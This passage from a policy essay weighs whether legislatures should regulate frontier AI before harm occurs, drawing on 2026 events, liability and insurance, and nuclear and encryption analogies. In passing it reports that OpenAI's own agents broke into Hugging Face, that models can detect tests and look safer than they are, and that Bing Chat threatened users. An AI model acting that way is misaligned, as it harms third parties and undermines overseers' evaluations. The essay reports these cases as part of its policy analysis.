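The prediction that legislatures will not act without harm suggests that they will act after it, but the record of 2026 gives little support to that. One explanation is that the harm was too small or too remote from most people's lives. In a September poll cited by AP, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but the binding rules voters obtained were mainly about more local matters. Crowell & Moring count more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres that voters approved in November, and Newsom signed seven bills on the centres' use of energy and water. People can see a data centre and its effect on their electricity bill, but hardly anyone noticed the break-in at Hugging Face when it happened.

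Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September, warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. But the president is opposed, and Wiblin expects that overcoming a veto would take another demonstration at least as shocking.

Legislators sometimes respond to events that harmed no one. According to anonymous sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Coxon's resignation did more than any other event to bring about bipartisan Senate talks on a safety bill. Similarly, Congress tightened the law on pathogens in 1996 after Larry Wayne Harris bought plague bacteria by post, though he harmed no one. In such cases, legislators are responding to alarm. Deaths reliably cause alarm,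 but a credible warning or a near miss can sometimes cause it too.

Alarm also doesn't guarantee a stricter law. In October Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would require outside evaluators to report imminent risks within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model created a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage. The bill would also override some state laws, including SB 53. Lau and colleagues report that AI safety advocates criticised the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic replied that it would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. Baker Botts trace the draft to a framework Anthropic published in June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

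That date fits a pattern. Kefauver's drug bill had been in development for three years when the thalidomide story broke, and the bill that became the 1938 act had been pending for five. A disaster can win a bill enough votes, but legislators in a hurry tend to pass a text that already exists. Both Wiblin and the reader with the five conditions therefore advise people who want AI laws to draft them now. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act for the new Congress, with wider duties to report incidents.

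Mandatory reporting seems the easiest of these ideas to pass without another shock. It is narrow and fairly inexpensive, and ČT24 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament they would welcome it, while admitting that disclosure is currently voluntary. A government power to forbid a release would cost the companies much more. Judging by the history of drug and steamboat regulation, Congress is less likely to create that power before people have died.

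## What justifies acting before harm

Congress may not pass a costly rule until people have died, but whether it should wait is a separate question. Several critics of AI regulation think a legislature should wait even when it has the votes to act. They argue that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do, that early rules are hard to undo, and that experience leads to better laws.

### The case for waiting

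John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, made the argument about foresight in a 2024 essay, "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax". Stanford Law School's *The Digitalist Papers*, which introduces the collection containing the essay, quotes his claim that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy". Sooran's *Cochrane’s Law* reproduces passages in which Cochrane says that nobody has ever foreseen the social and political effects of a new technology, from movable type to Twitter, and that legislators have usually written rules as side effects appeared. He doubts that an aeroplane safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for today's Boeing 737 without killing air travel.

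Cochrane also counts what societies lose when they ban or delay something useful. China's emperors banned ocean voyages in 1430, and the Europeans took over the seas. Europe has all but banned genetically modified crops, without evidence that they harm anyone. Farmers have grown very little rice enriched with vitamin A, so he is wrong to say that it has saved the eyesight of millions. But if the rice works as its developers hope, its actual history supports his argument better, because some children have gone blind while regulators and courts held up the crop, and nobody counts them as victims of regulation.

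His argument is strongest against rules meant to protect society or democracy as a whole. It is much easier to predict that a model that can break into a hardened browser will be useful to criminals than to predict how AI will affect elections. The chemists who warned about spray cans in 1974 correctly made a narrower prediction of the first kind.

The aeroplane comparison also depends on accidents being small. Early crashes killed a few people at a time, so engineers could study each wreck and build a better aircraft. Cochrane includes nuclear power among the technologies whose dangers people dealt with as they emerged, but Congress put nuclear material under government ownership in 1946, before any commercial reactor existed. Even if regulators strangled the industry in the 1970s, as he says, that would not show that Congress should have let anyone own plutonium until something went wrong.

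The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints part of Sooran's conclusion, in which he criticises a fellow economist, Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu had written that disrupting a complex society has unforeseen consequences, so we should pay more attention to how new technology could affect our institutions. Sooran calls this a non sequitur because it asks us to predict the unpredictable. But paying attention does not require prediction, and a duty to report incidents, for example, is most useful when nobody knows what the incidents will be.

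Legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that early rules become hard to change. Once a statute is in force, companies organise their business around it, and the people who earn a living from compliance want to keep it. A big state's mistakes can also spread to other states. California's 1975 fire-safety rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and manufacturers across the country added flame retardants that may be toxic to their sofas. California did not drop the test that had encouraged the chemicals until 2013.

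Some early rules are easier to relax. The National Institutes of Health could relax its DNA guidelines without asking Congress because they were only conditions on research funding.

Dickinson and Frazier suggest three ways to make a statute easier to correct. A sunset clause makes the statute expire unless legislators renew it. A sunrise clause keeps it from taking effect until some condition is met, such as an agency having the experts to enforce it. A retrospective review requires the legislature to check whether the law has reduced the harm it was meant to reduce. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians have the patience for any of these, so they would mostly rely on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case.

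Judges can apply existing standards such as reasonable care to new machines, and each lawsuit brings out facts about what went wrong. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, a court can apply defamation law. Lawsuits work well for defamation but less well for a catastrophe, because a claim for damages normally requires someone who has already suffered a loss. Court rulings can also become difficult to change, since lower courts must follow them until a higher court or a legislature changes the rule.

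### Is there time to wait?

Dean Ball gave the most precise version of the argument in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, written in 2024 while California was considering SB 1047. He said he would not necessarily be shocked if evidence of catastrophic risk appeared soon. He argued that legislators could write a better law once they had such evidence, and that it would probably push the federal government to act. He thought the federal government was better suited to the job than California.

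Ball thought that anyone who called this too risky had to believe three things together. Models would have to leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe. They would also have to be out of control, because someone had published the weights, a company had guarded its model badly, or a hostile group had built its own. And governments would have to stay indifferent for the perhaps 6 to 18 months in which this happened. He found the leap quite believable, but the indifference very hard to believe, given how quickly the US government took control of daily life in the pandemic.

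The danger is less likely because it requires all three beliefs to be true, but it may not be negligible. To use made-up figures, someone who gives the three beliefs chances of 50, 40 and 30 per cent, and treats them as independent, should put the chance of all three at 6 per cent. Most people would pay for protection against a 6 per cent chance of a catastrophe. Hyperdimensional concludes that a disaster with no time to respond is "not literally impossible, but it is unlikely", which leaves open how much a state should spend to prevent one.

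The events of 2026 bear on all three beliefs. In the AI Security Institute's simulated attack, Mythos Preview got only somewhat further on average than the next best model. This looks more like steady progress than a sudden jump, which supports Ball's position.

The record gives less support to his argument that companies which keep their weights private can watch for customers who misuse a model and cut them off. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, not a customer's.

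Ball's forecast about governments is only half right so far. Members of Congress wrote several bills within months of the attack, but Congress has not passed any. Less than five months have gone by, and Ball had 6 to 18 months in mind, so it is too early to call him wrong.

Ball has changed his position and now wants the government to supervise AI companies roughly as it supervises banks. This fits his 2024 concession that radically more capable models might call for a new kind of regulation.

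Cochrane seems to have changed less. In a podcast that was online by August 2026, he and Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute discussed a statement on AI by prominent economists. Bourne, who describes Cochrane as a critic of the statement, says in *That Economists' Statement About AI* that they talked about jobs and the dangers of letting government "steer" a technology with an uncertain future. Neither subject has much to do with cyberattacks, so the conversation is weak evidence of Cochrane's view of the summer's breaches.

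Dickinson and Frazier wrote in September 2025, before those breaches, but they already allowed for narrow, temporary statutes where AI creates truly new risks to a whole system. They could therefore now support a reporting law with an expiry date without contradicting themselves.

### What counts as evidence

A legislature can have evidence of a danger before anyone is hurt, so waiting for evidence, as Ball wanted, doesn't have to mean waiting for harm. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of scholars to advise the state. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count theory, simulation, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and comparison with past cases as evidence, alongside observed harm. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

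The example is persuasive, but the physicists had better grounds for prediction than AI forecasters do. They had a well-tested theory of chain reactions, and no comparable theory predicts what a model will be able to do after training. Even so, the physicists were unsure how large the explosion would be. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, they ran a betting pool on the yield, with guesses from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual yield was somewhat more than 20,000 tons. Theory can show that something is dangerous long before it can show how dangerous, and a legislator choosing between a reporting duty and a ban needs to know both.

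Bommasani and colleagues also report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in one evaluation. But they warn that exam results can be a poor guide to what a model does in practice, and answering questions about viruses is very different from growing one. They also report that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a test may make a model look safer than it is.

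They take no position on any particular bill. They recommend that policymakers look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. They also favour disclosure by developers, independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm.

In response to the worry that early rules become hard to change, they argue that early technology does too. Some of the internet designers' choices persisted after their risks became clear because so much else depended on them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the same difficulty in 1980. A technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody knows yet what is wrong with it. By the time people know, it is expensive to change. Dickinson and Frazier mention this problem only for rules, but a fair comparison would include technology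 as well.

### Who benefits from a high bar of proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, are more suspicious of calls to wait for evidence, because tobacco and fossil fuel companies used such calls for decades to delay regulation. They print three unlabelled quotations and invite the reader to guess who said each. In one, a doctor tells Congress in 1965 not to act against tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In another, a scientist argues against climate action in 1990. The third comes from a letter about SB 1047 that members of Congress sent Newsom in 2024.

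The quotations sound alike, but that doesn't show whether the members of Congress were wrong. People with a financial interest in delay may also have a good argument for it. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the companies were trying to discredit it. No AI model had caused mass casualties by 2024, so the letter's claim that there was little scientific evidence of such harm was at least reasonable to debate.

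Casper and colleagues are more convincing on why the evidence is incomplete. Companies choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, and much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect.

They add that a system can work well for years before it fails, and cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine times before it broke apart in 1986. The example supports a different lesson, because NASA launched despite evidence of the danger. Earlier flights had damaged seals of the type that failed, and engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against the launch.

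Their main proposal is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with a system, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation limits how they do it, as a law requiring nutrition labels does. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a labelling law at once, because the law produces the missing information.

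Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules for AI. A government would set up an institute to study the risks. Developers would have to register their frontier models and describe how they intend each one to behave. They would document their own risk assessments and those of an independent assessor, their plans for reducing the risks, and what they learn from monitoring a model after release. They would also document their security measures, computing resources and procedures for shutting a model down. Regulators could read these documents in full, and the public could read an edited version. A court could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining rules would require labels on AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and require developers to report incidents promptly.

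Documents matter so much in this scheme because companies have a reason not to write risks down. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank, partly because of Ford's own crash tests and cost estimates. Because such records can be used against a company in court, lawyers commonly advise engineers to be careful about describing dangers in emails. If the law requires every developer to document its risks, a careful company no longer puts itself at a disadvantage by doing so.

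By Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union had nine of the 15 rules fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one. No country they examined let courts compare documents. California, Illinois and other American states have since filled some of the gaps.

Casper and colleagues argue that such rules impose very little burden, and call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". Dickinson and Frazier's best evidence against this is the environmental impact statements that federal agencies must write before they approve major projects. Each costs perhaps $250,000 to $2 million, and a government watchdog found little information on whether the benefits justify the cost. Disclosure can also create a false sense of safety if nobody at the agency understands what the companies send in.

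A sum of $2 million is trivial for a frontier developer with billions in revenue but not for a university laboratory, so the rules need a threshold that leaves small developers out. A public institute with its own experts would help with the other problem, and Casper and colleagues put one first on their list. A sunrise clause could delay the duties until the institute had hired its experts, but a legislature could then delay the law forever by never paying for them.

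Some opponents fear that the information companies hand over will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not need protecting from what it might learn. I find this convincing as long as the law requires only facts about safety. It would be less convincing if officials could demand whatever they liked, a power that worries Patel.

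### The precautionary principle

A process rule cannot stop a dangerous release. People often appeal to the precautionary principle to justify a power to stop one. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed on a cautious version of the principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment.

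This version only rules out a bad excuse and does not specify which measures to take. Because the measures must be cost-effective, someone still has to compare their costs and benefits. Scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further, and said that anyone who wants to carry on a risky activity should have to prove it safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the stronger version forbids every course of action, including regulation. Suppose a company has a model that finds flaws in hospital software. Releasing it might help criminals attack hospitals, but withholding it might leave the flaws in place until criminals find them by other means. Neither the company nor a regulator can prove either choice safe, so the principle rules out both.

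Bommasani and colleagues quote an international panel of scientists that calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if capabilities jump suddenly, a government that waited for stronger evidence may no longer be able to reduce the risk.

Precaution is easier to defend when a needless restriction can be reversed but the harm it is meant to prevent cannot. Judge Warren reasoned this way about the hydrogen-bomb article. A six-month delay to a cyber model fits his reasoning fairly well. A permanent worldwide ban on better AI fits less well, because lifting the ban would not bring back people who died for want of a medicine that AI might have discovered. Supporters of a ban can still argue that extinction would be far worse, but then they are weighing the size and likelihood of two irreversible losses.

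### When damages are enough

Acting before harm is also unnecessary if the threat of paying damages already makes companies careful. In 1984 Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, described four conditions that determine whether a society should rely on liability after harm or on rules before it.

Liability works well when a company knows more about its risks than the state does, because the company can then choose the cheapest precautions. It works badly when the company could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, since courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless companies alike. Shavell concluded that a society should often use both liability and regulation.

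Frontier developers know more about their models than any official does, but they may not know enough. In October 2026 Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes its warning that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an AP story in Boston 25 News, reported that the company also said AI might progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models.

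A company can't guard against an ability it hasn't noticed. A regulator may not have noticed it either, so this is a stronger reason to require tests than to let officials dictate how companies build models. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can learn a good deal about a model if the developer gives it access.

A developer may also avoid being sued. OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to find, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. If a model helps someone steal $100 from each of a million people, the total loss is $100 million, but hardly any of the victims will hire a lawyer. OpenAI was slow to notice its agent's breach in Australia, and nobody sues over a breach if the company doesn't look for it and the victim doesn't notice it. California bars defendants from blaming the AI, but that helps only victims who have found someone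 to sue.

Shavell's usual reason for preferring courts is the administrative cost of regulation. This is a strong objection to a rule that covers every small firm with a chatbot, since inspecting every business that uses AI would be enormously expensive. It has little force against a rule confined to companies that train frontier models, because there are few of them to inspect.

### Who could pay for an AI disaster

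The greatest weakness of liability seems to be that the company responsible may be unable to pay. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes its business and risks to investors, with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and had amended it three times by 17 November. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic says in the filing that a catastrophic incident could do so much harm that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover it. Anthropic also says that it may be unable to buy insurance for some AI-related liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

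A risk listed in an IPO filing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies list every risk they can think of in case investors sue over one they left out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a finance professor who says such long lists are common. Anthropic had the same reason to mention a catastrophe, and it was not estimating how likely one was.

Insurers' behaviour is better evidence. OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that is a threshold for catastrophic risk under California's SB 53.

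Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion settlement in a copyright case, which involved no physical injury. Businesses that use AI may also have gaps in their coverage. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

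Insurers were also cautious about nuclear power in 1957, and the market for AI cover is still young. Bloomberg Law notes that most AI accidents could be severe but not catastrophic, and that many of these may be insurable. A claim over unauthorised payments by an AI agent, or over a worker injured by a robot, is fairly ordinary.

A large developer can also pay a lot without insurance. The blogger thezvi estimated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. It could pay for $1 billion of damage many times over, so the threat of a lawsuit should make it take the risk of such an accident seriously.

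But Anthropic has promised much of its money to others. It reported $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, mostly for future years, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). If a disaster destroyed its business, the victims would compete with its suppliers for whatever was left. If a model helped to kill a million people, the loss would exceed $10 trillion at the usual American government figure of more than $10 million per life. That is several times what the company is worth.

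Liability therefore seems adequate for most of the harm frontier models are likely to do, but not for the worst of it. Congress could require developers to carry more insurance or to share one another's losses, as reactor owners do. That would raise the money available to victims and give insurers a reason to inspect developers. But it would not cover a loss larger than developers and insurers could pay together, so the case for rules before harm rests mainly on rare, very large events.

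### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on those events. Suppose a rule causes losses of 2 units a year, including the benefits people miss out on because of it, and cuts the yearly chance of a first serious event from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The rule breaks even if the event would cause a loss of 200 units, because cutting the chance of that loss by one percentage point is worth 2 units a year.

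Now suppose that 90 per cent of such events would cause losses of 50 units and 10 per cent would cause losses of 5,000. The average loss is 545 units (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 5,000). The rule then saves 5.45 units a year on average, well above its cost of 2.

But nine times out of ten, the first event would cause a loss of only 50. Anyone who judged the rule by that event would value it at half a unit a year and conclude that it had not been worth having. They would be wrong, because almost all of the rule's value comes from a kind of event they had not seen.

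A decade without a serious event would not show whether the rule worked either. The chance of such a decade is about 82 per cent without the rule and about 90 per cent with it, a difference too small to detect in one country's record. Cochrane's advice to learn from experience works for aeroplanes, which fly millions of times a year, but much less well for an event that might happen once in fifty years.

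The same arithmetic counts against the rule if it costs 6 units a year, because it still saves only 5.45. Supporters can't defend it just by saying that a catastrophe would be terrible, since the calculation already includes a loss a hundred times larger than the usual one.

They could justify it by showing that slightly more of the events would be huge. At a cost of 6, the rule breaks even if about 11 per cent of events cost 5,000. At a cost of 2, it needs only about 3 per cent. No one can tell 10 per cent from 11 for a disaster that has never happened. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists whom Casper and colleagues quote, go further and say that estimating the probability of such risks is not meaningful, because there are no past data to check the estimate against. That is a serious problem for the rule at a cost of 6, but at a cost of 2 the rule would still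 be justified even if the estimate were quite far off.

Waiting can be worthwhile even for the cheap rule. Suppose a year's delay would teach legislators how to get the same protection for 1 unit a year instead of 2. Waiting a year loses 3.45 units, the rule's net benefit for that year. The better rule then saves 1 unit a year, which more than makes up for the loss after four years under that rule.

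That calculation holds only if legislators who act now cannot later replace the more expensive rule. If they can replace it after a year, they get the protection at once and the savings later, and waiting gains them nothing. Dickinson and Frazier offer the sunset clause as a second-best option for legislators who insist on acting, but a sunset clause that works removes much of the reason to wait.

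## Arguing from past technologies

Nobody has records of past AI catastrophes to replace the invented figures in that calculation, so people use evidence from older technologies. Supporters of early rules usually cite nuclear energy, while opponents often cite encryption, which the American government tried to control for most of the 1990s and then largely stopped controlling.

An argument from a past technology has three parts: a past case, the features it shares with AI, and a conclusion applied from that case to AI. For example, a senator might argue that governments license nuclear reactors because an accident could kill thousands, and should license frontier models for the same reason. The past case is the reactor, the shared feature is the possible scale of an accident, and the conclusion is that a licence should be required.

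### Four tests for an analogy

1. Cause. Did the shared features produce the result? Reactors and data centres both need a lot of cooling water, but that is not why governments license reactors.
2. Difference. Does AI differ in some way that would undo the result? Reactor licences work partly because nobody can copy a reactor onto a hard drive.
3. Selection. Why did the speaker choose this case and not another? A supporter of strict rules can cite thalidomide, and an opponent can cite Britain's red flag law.
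4. Stage. Which part of the history is the speaker citing? American nuclear law meant government ownership in 1946 and licences for private companies by 1954.

A conclusion can still be true when the analogy for it fails, but then it needs other support.

Even an analogy that passes is fairly weak evidence. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without its treaties to see what would have happened. There has been only one nuclear age, and the surviving records may be biased. Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, and reports that scholars who use nuclear history acknowledge these limits.

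### What researchers borrow from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz, of Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then checked the reference lists of the works she found. She kept works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on nuclear history. She left out those that barely examined a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

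The 43 works therefore show how people use the comparison, but their number is not evidence that it is sound. A scholar who decided that nothing could be learned from nuclear history would probably not have written a paper that met the selection criteria.

Hatz sorts the works into four groups by the problem they address. One group covers the years when physicists knew a bomb was possible but nobody had built one. Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited success at best. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project anyway. He concludes that developers shouldn't leave safety work until just before they build very powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for it.

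The Baruch Plan was an American proposal of 1946 to give an international body control of uranium and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the scholars Hatz reviews, argue that the shock of the bomb briefly made such ideas respectable, but the plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make the American lead permanent, and they expect an AI plan with the same flaw to fail too.

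Some scholars of international security borrow from deterrence theory. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each great power holds back from seeking dominance because the others could sabotage its data centres. Others compare advanced chips to plutonium, as a scarce ingredient that can be controlled. Most of these scholars avoid calling the overall competition an arms race because AI has so many uses besides weapons.

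A third set of works concerns treaties and international institutions, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Hatz found that most works on an "IAEA for AI" also stress that the agency is a poor model for AI, because software is hard to inspect and changes quickly. Baker, among the more hopeful authors, thinks inspections could work if they focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance.

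The remaining works are about safety regulation within one country. They borrow licensing, liability and insurance rules, and the duty to report accidents and near misses. This group is the newest, and Hatz considers it quite optimistic.

Hatz defends the analogy between nuclear technology and AI against critics who say the two are too different. She argues that nuclear history can provide concepts and warnings about mistakes, and make bold proposals thinkable, without a close match between the technologies. She is right about concepts and bold proposals, which don't depend on history repeating itself, but some of the warnings do. If the Baruch Plan failed because of Stalin's particular suspicions, we can learn much less from its failure about how China would receive an American plan for AI.

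### How AI differs from the bomb

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons to drop the comparison. The first is that AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and people value nuclear knowledge mostly for weapons, whereas businesses of every kind use AI.

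AI also lacks an ingredient that governments can keep from others. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and the countries that control these can refuse to sell them. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. One company in Taiwan makes most of these chips, using machines from one company in the Netherlands, but smugglers have still taken large numbers of restricted chips to China. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and finished models are easy to copy.

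The third difference is what a country gains. Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, so other countries have a clear line to defend. A model slightly worse than the best is only slightly less useful, and there is no obvious point at which a country "has" AI.

Klyman and Piliero add that most AI developers are private. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. A government that signs an AI treaty is therefore making promises about systems it does not possess.

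These differences are a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI. That treaty depends on nuclear materials being rare and fairly easy to detect. AI shares the potential for disaster but only some of the scarcity. The analogy is therefore weak both because the technologies differ and because the danger they share is not what made plutonium controllable.

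The nuclear precedent better supports controls on chips, because nuclear controls worked by restricting a physical input. But Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, warn that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation, and that nothing in nuclear history resembles a developer publishing its model's weights.

The choice of case matters too. Klyman and Piliero cite researchers at Cambridge who suggested 55 analogies for AI. Nuclear weapons are the natural choice for someone thinking about the worst possible harm, but germ weapons could also kill millions, and their history is less encouraging. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972, then ran a huge secret programme for almost two decades. The treaty had no inspectors. Anyone who cites the nuclear treaty as proof that states can control a catastrophic technology should explain why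 controls on AI will not fail as those on germ weapons did, since germs, like AI, are small, cheap to copy and useful in medicine.

The lesson from nuclear weapons depends on which stage of their history AI is compared to. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed, but countries signed the non-proliferation treaty in 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. If AI is now at a stage comparable to 1946, a treaty may be a long way off. Hatz adds that AI may move from one stage to the next before scholars have finished writing about the first.

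### Licensing at home

Most of these objections are about arms control between states. A domestic safety licence only has to make companies in one country run their systems carefully, and it can do some good even if a company elsewhere is careless.

Private firms build most AI models, which is a problem for a treaty but not for a licence, since private firms also run most American reactors. A licence also doesn't depend on a sharp line between having AI and not having it, and reactor inspectors routinely deal with different sizes and designs. Copying is a problem for both, but a smaller one for a licence as long as the best models stay on their developers' servers. A licence at home would protect people much less if free models from abroad were nearly as capable.

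Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, recommend a standard called affirmative safety. The developer has to show that its activities keep certain risks below a level fixed in advance, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that those activities are dangerous. Others want a single outside body with technical expertise to monitor a system from development through to use. Trout looks to the nuclear industry's mix of insurance, government backing and capped liability.

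The nuclear precedent also has a weak point, because AI models are harder to predict than reactors. Engineers can calculate how hot a reactor will get if a pump fails, but nobody can calculate what a new model will do when a stranger gives it an unusual task. Scholars in Hatz's review concede that models are opaque and that it may be unclear what "safe" means for them. Nuclear regulation also took decades to develop. America's first full-scale commercial plant started up in 1957, but its regulators did not adopt numerical safety goals until 1986. An AI agency that had to enforce such numbers in its first year would lack the decades of operating records that nuclear regulators had.

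Critics can reject the comparison with the bomb and still support acting before harm occurs, and their own suggestions are less permissive than they sound. AI Frontiers recommends learning instead from bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, but the FDA's power to approve new drugs is stricter than anything in the American states' AI laws. Klyman and Piliero, who also mention medicines as a model, want developers to assess risks in secure facilities before deployment, as biologists do before dangerous work on pathogens.

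### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, it was used mostly by soldiers and spies. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let two people who had never met exchange secret messages over an open network. Businesses and private citizens soon had a use for it, and American intelligence agencies saw it as a threat to their ability to eavesdrop.

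The State Department treated encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a licence to export them. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston report in *Doomed to Repeat History* (2015) that in the mid-1990s the department generally refused licences for products with keys longer than 40 bits, though it was more lenient about software for banks.

A key is a secret number, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, and a thousand computers that each tried a million keys a second would test them all in less than 20 minutes. The same computers would need far longer than the age of the universe to test every 128-bit key, a length Americans could lawfully use at home. The limit thus let foreigners protect their messages from a colleague but not from the National Security Agency (NSA).

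The rule covered the export of encryption tools. Americans could still own and use whatever encryption they liked, and could send encrypted messages abroad. But some companies could not afford to make two versions of a product, so they sold the version with weak encryption to everybody.

The definition of an export led to some odd results. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked whether he could send a cryptography textbook abroad. The State Department said he could export the book but not a disk containing the programs printed in it. The Justice Department investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after his free encryption program, PGP, spread overseas from American websites, but it never charged him. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt a later version of PGP by scanning printed pages.

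The executive branch could end the export controls on encryption without Congress repealing anything. In 1996, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient one. His administration then relaxed the limits on key length, and in September 1999 it announced the end of nearly all restrictions on retail products.

### The Clipper chip

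Alongside the export rules, the government tried to give Americans strong encryption that it could still decrypt. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which manufacturers could build into telephones. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would keep a copy of each chip's key and use it when it had legal authority to listen.

Privacy groups objected to trusting the government with the keys, and companies doubted that foreigners would buy a phone that American officials could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to block the government's access while still using the chip's encryption. Criminals could have used the same method. The administration then proposed that private companies hold the keys and offered to relax the export rules for firms that agreed, but it eventually abandoned that plan too.

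The Clipper chip has also been used as an analogy in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Mondaq's *From Clipper Chips To Claude* claims that the episode established the principle that the government's wish for access does not automatically override engineers' judgement that a safety feature is essential. No court ruled on the chip, so the principle is not legally binding. The cases also differ in that the chip would have put a weakness into other people's phones, while the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use of a product it was paying for.

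### Bernstein and code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence even for his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued in 1995.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed with Bernstein that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. A rule that makes a scientist get permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts seldom allow.

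The government replied that it was regulating the code's function, not its expression. The judges answered that a small amount of "direct functionality" did not strip code of all protection as speech. They pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech.

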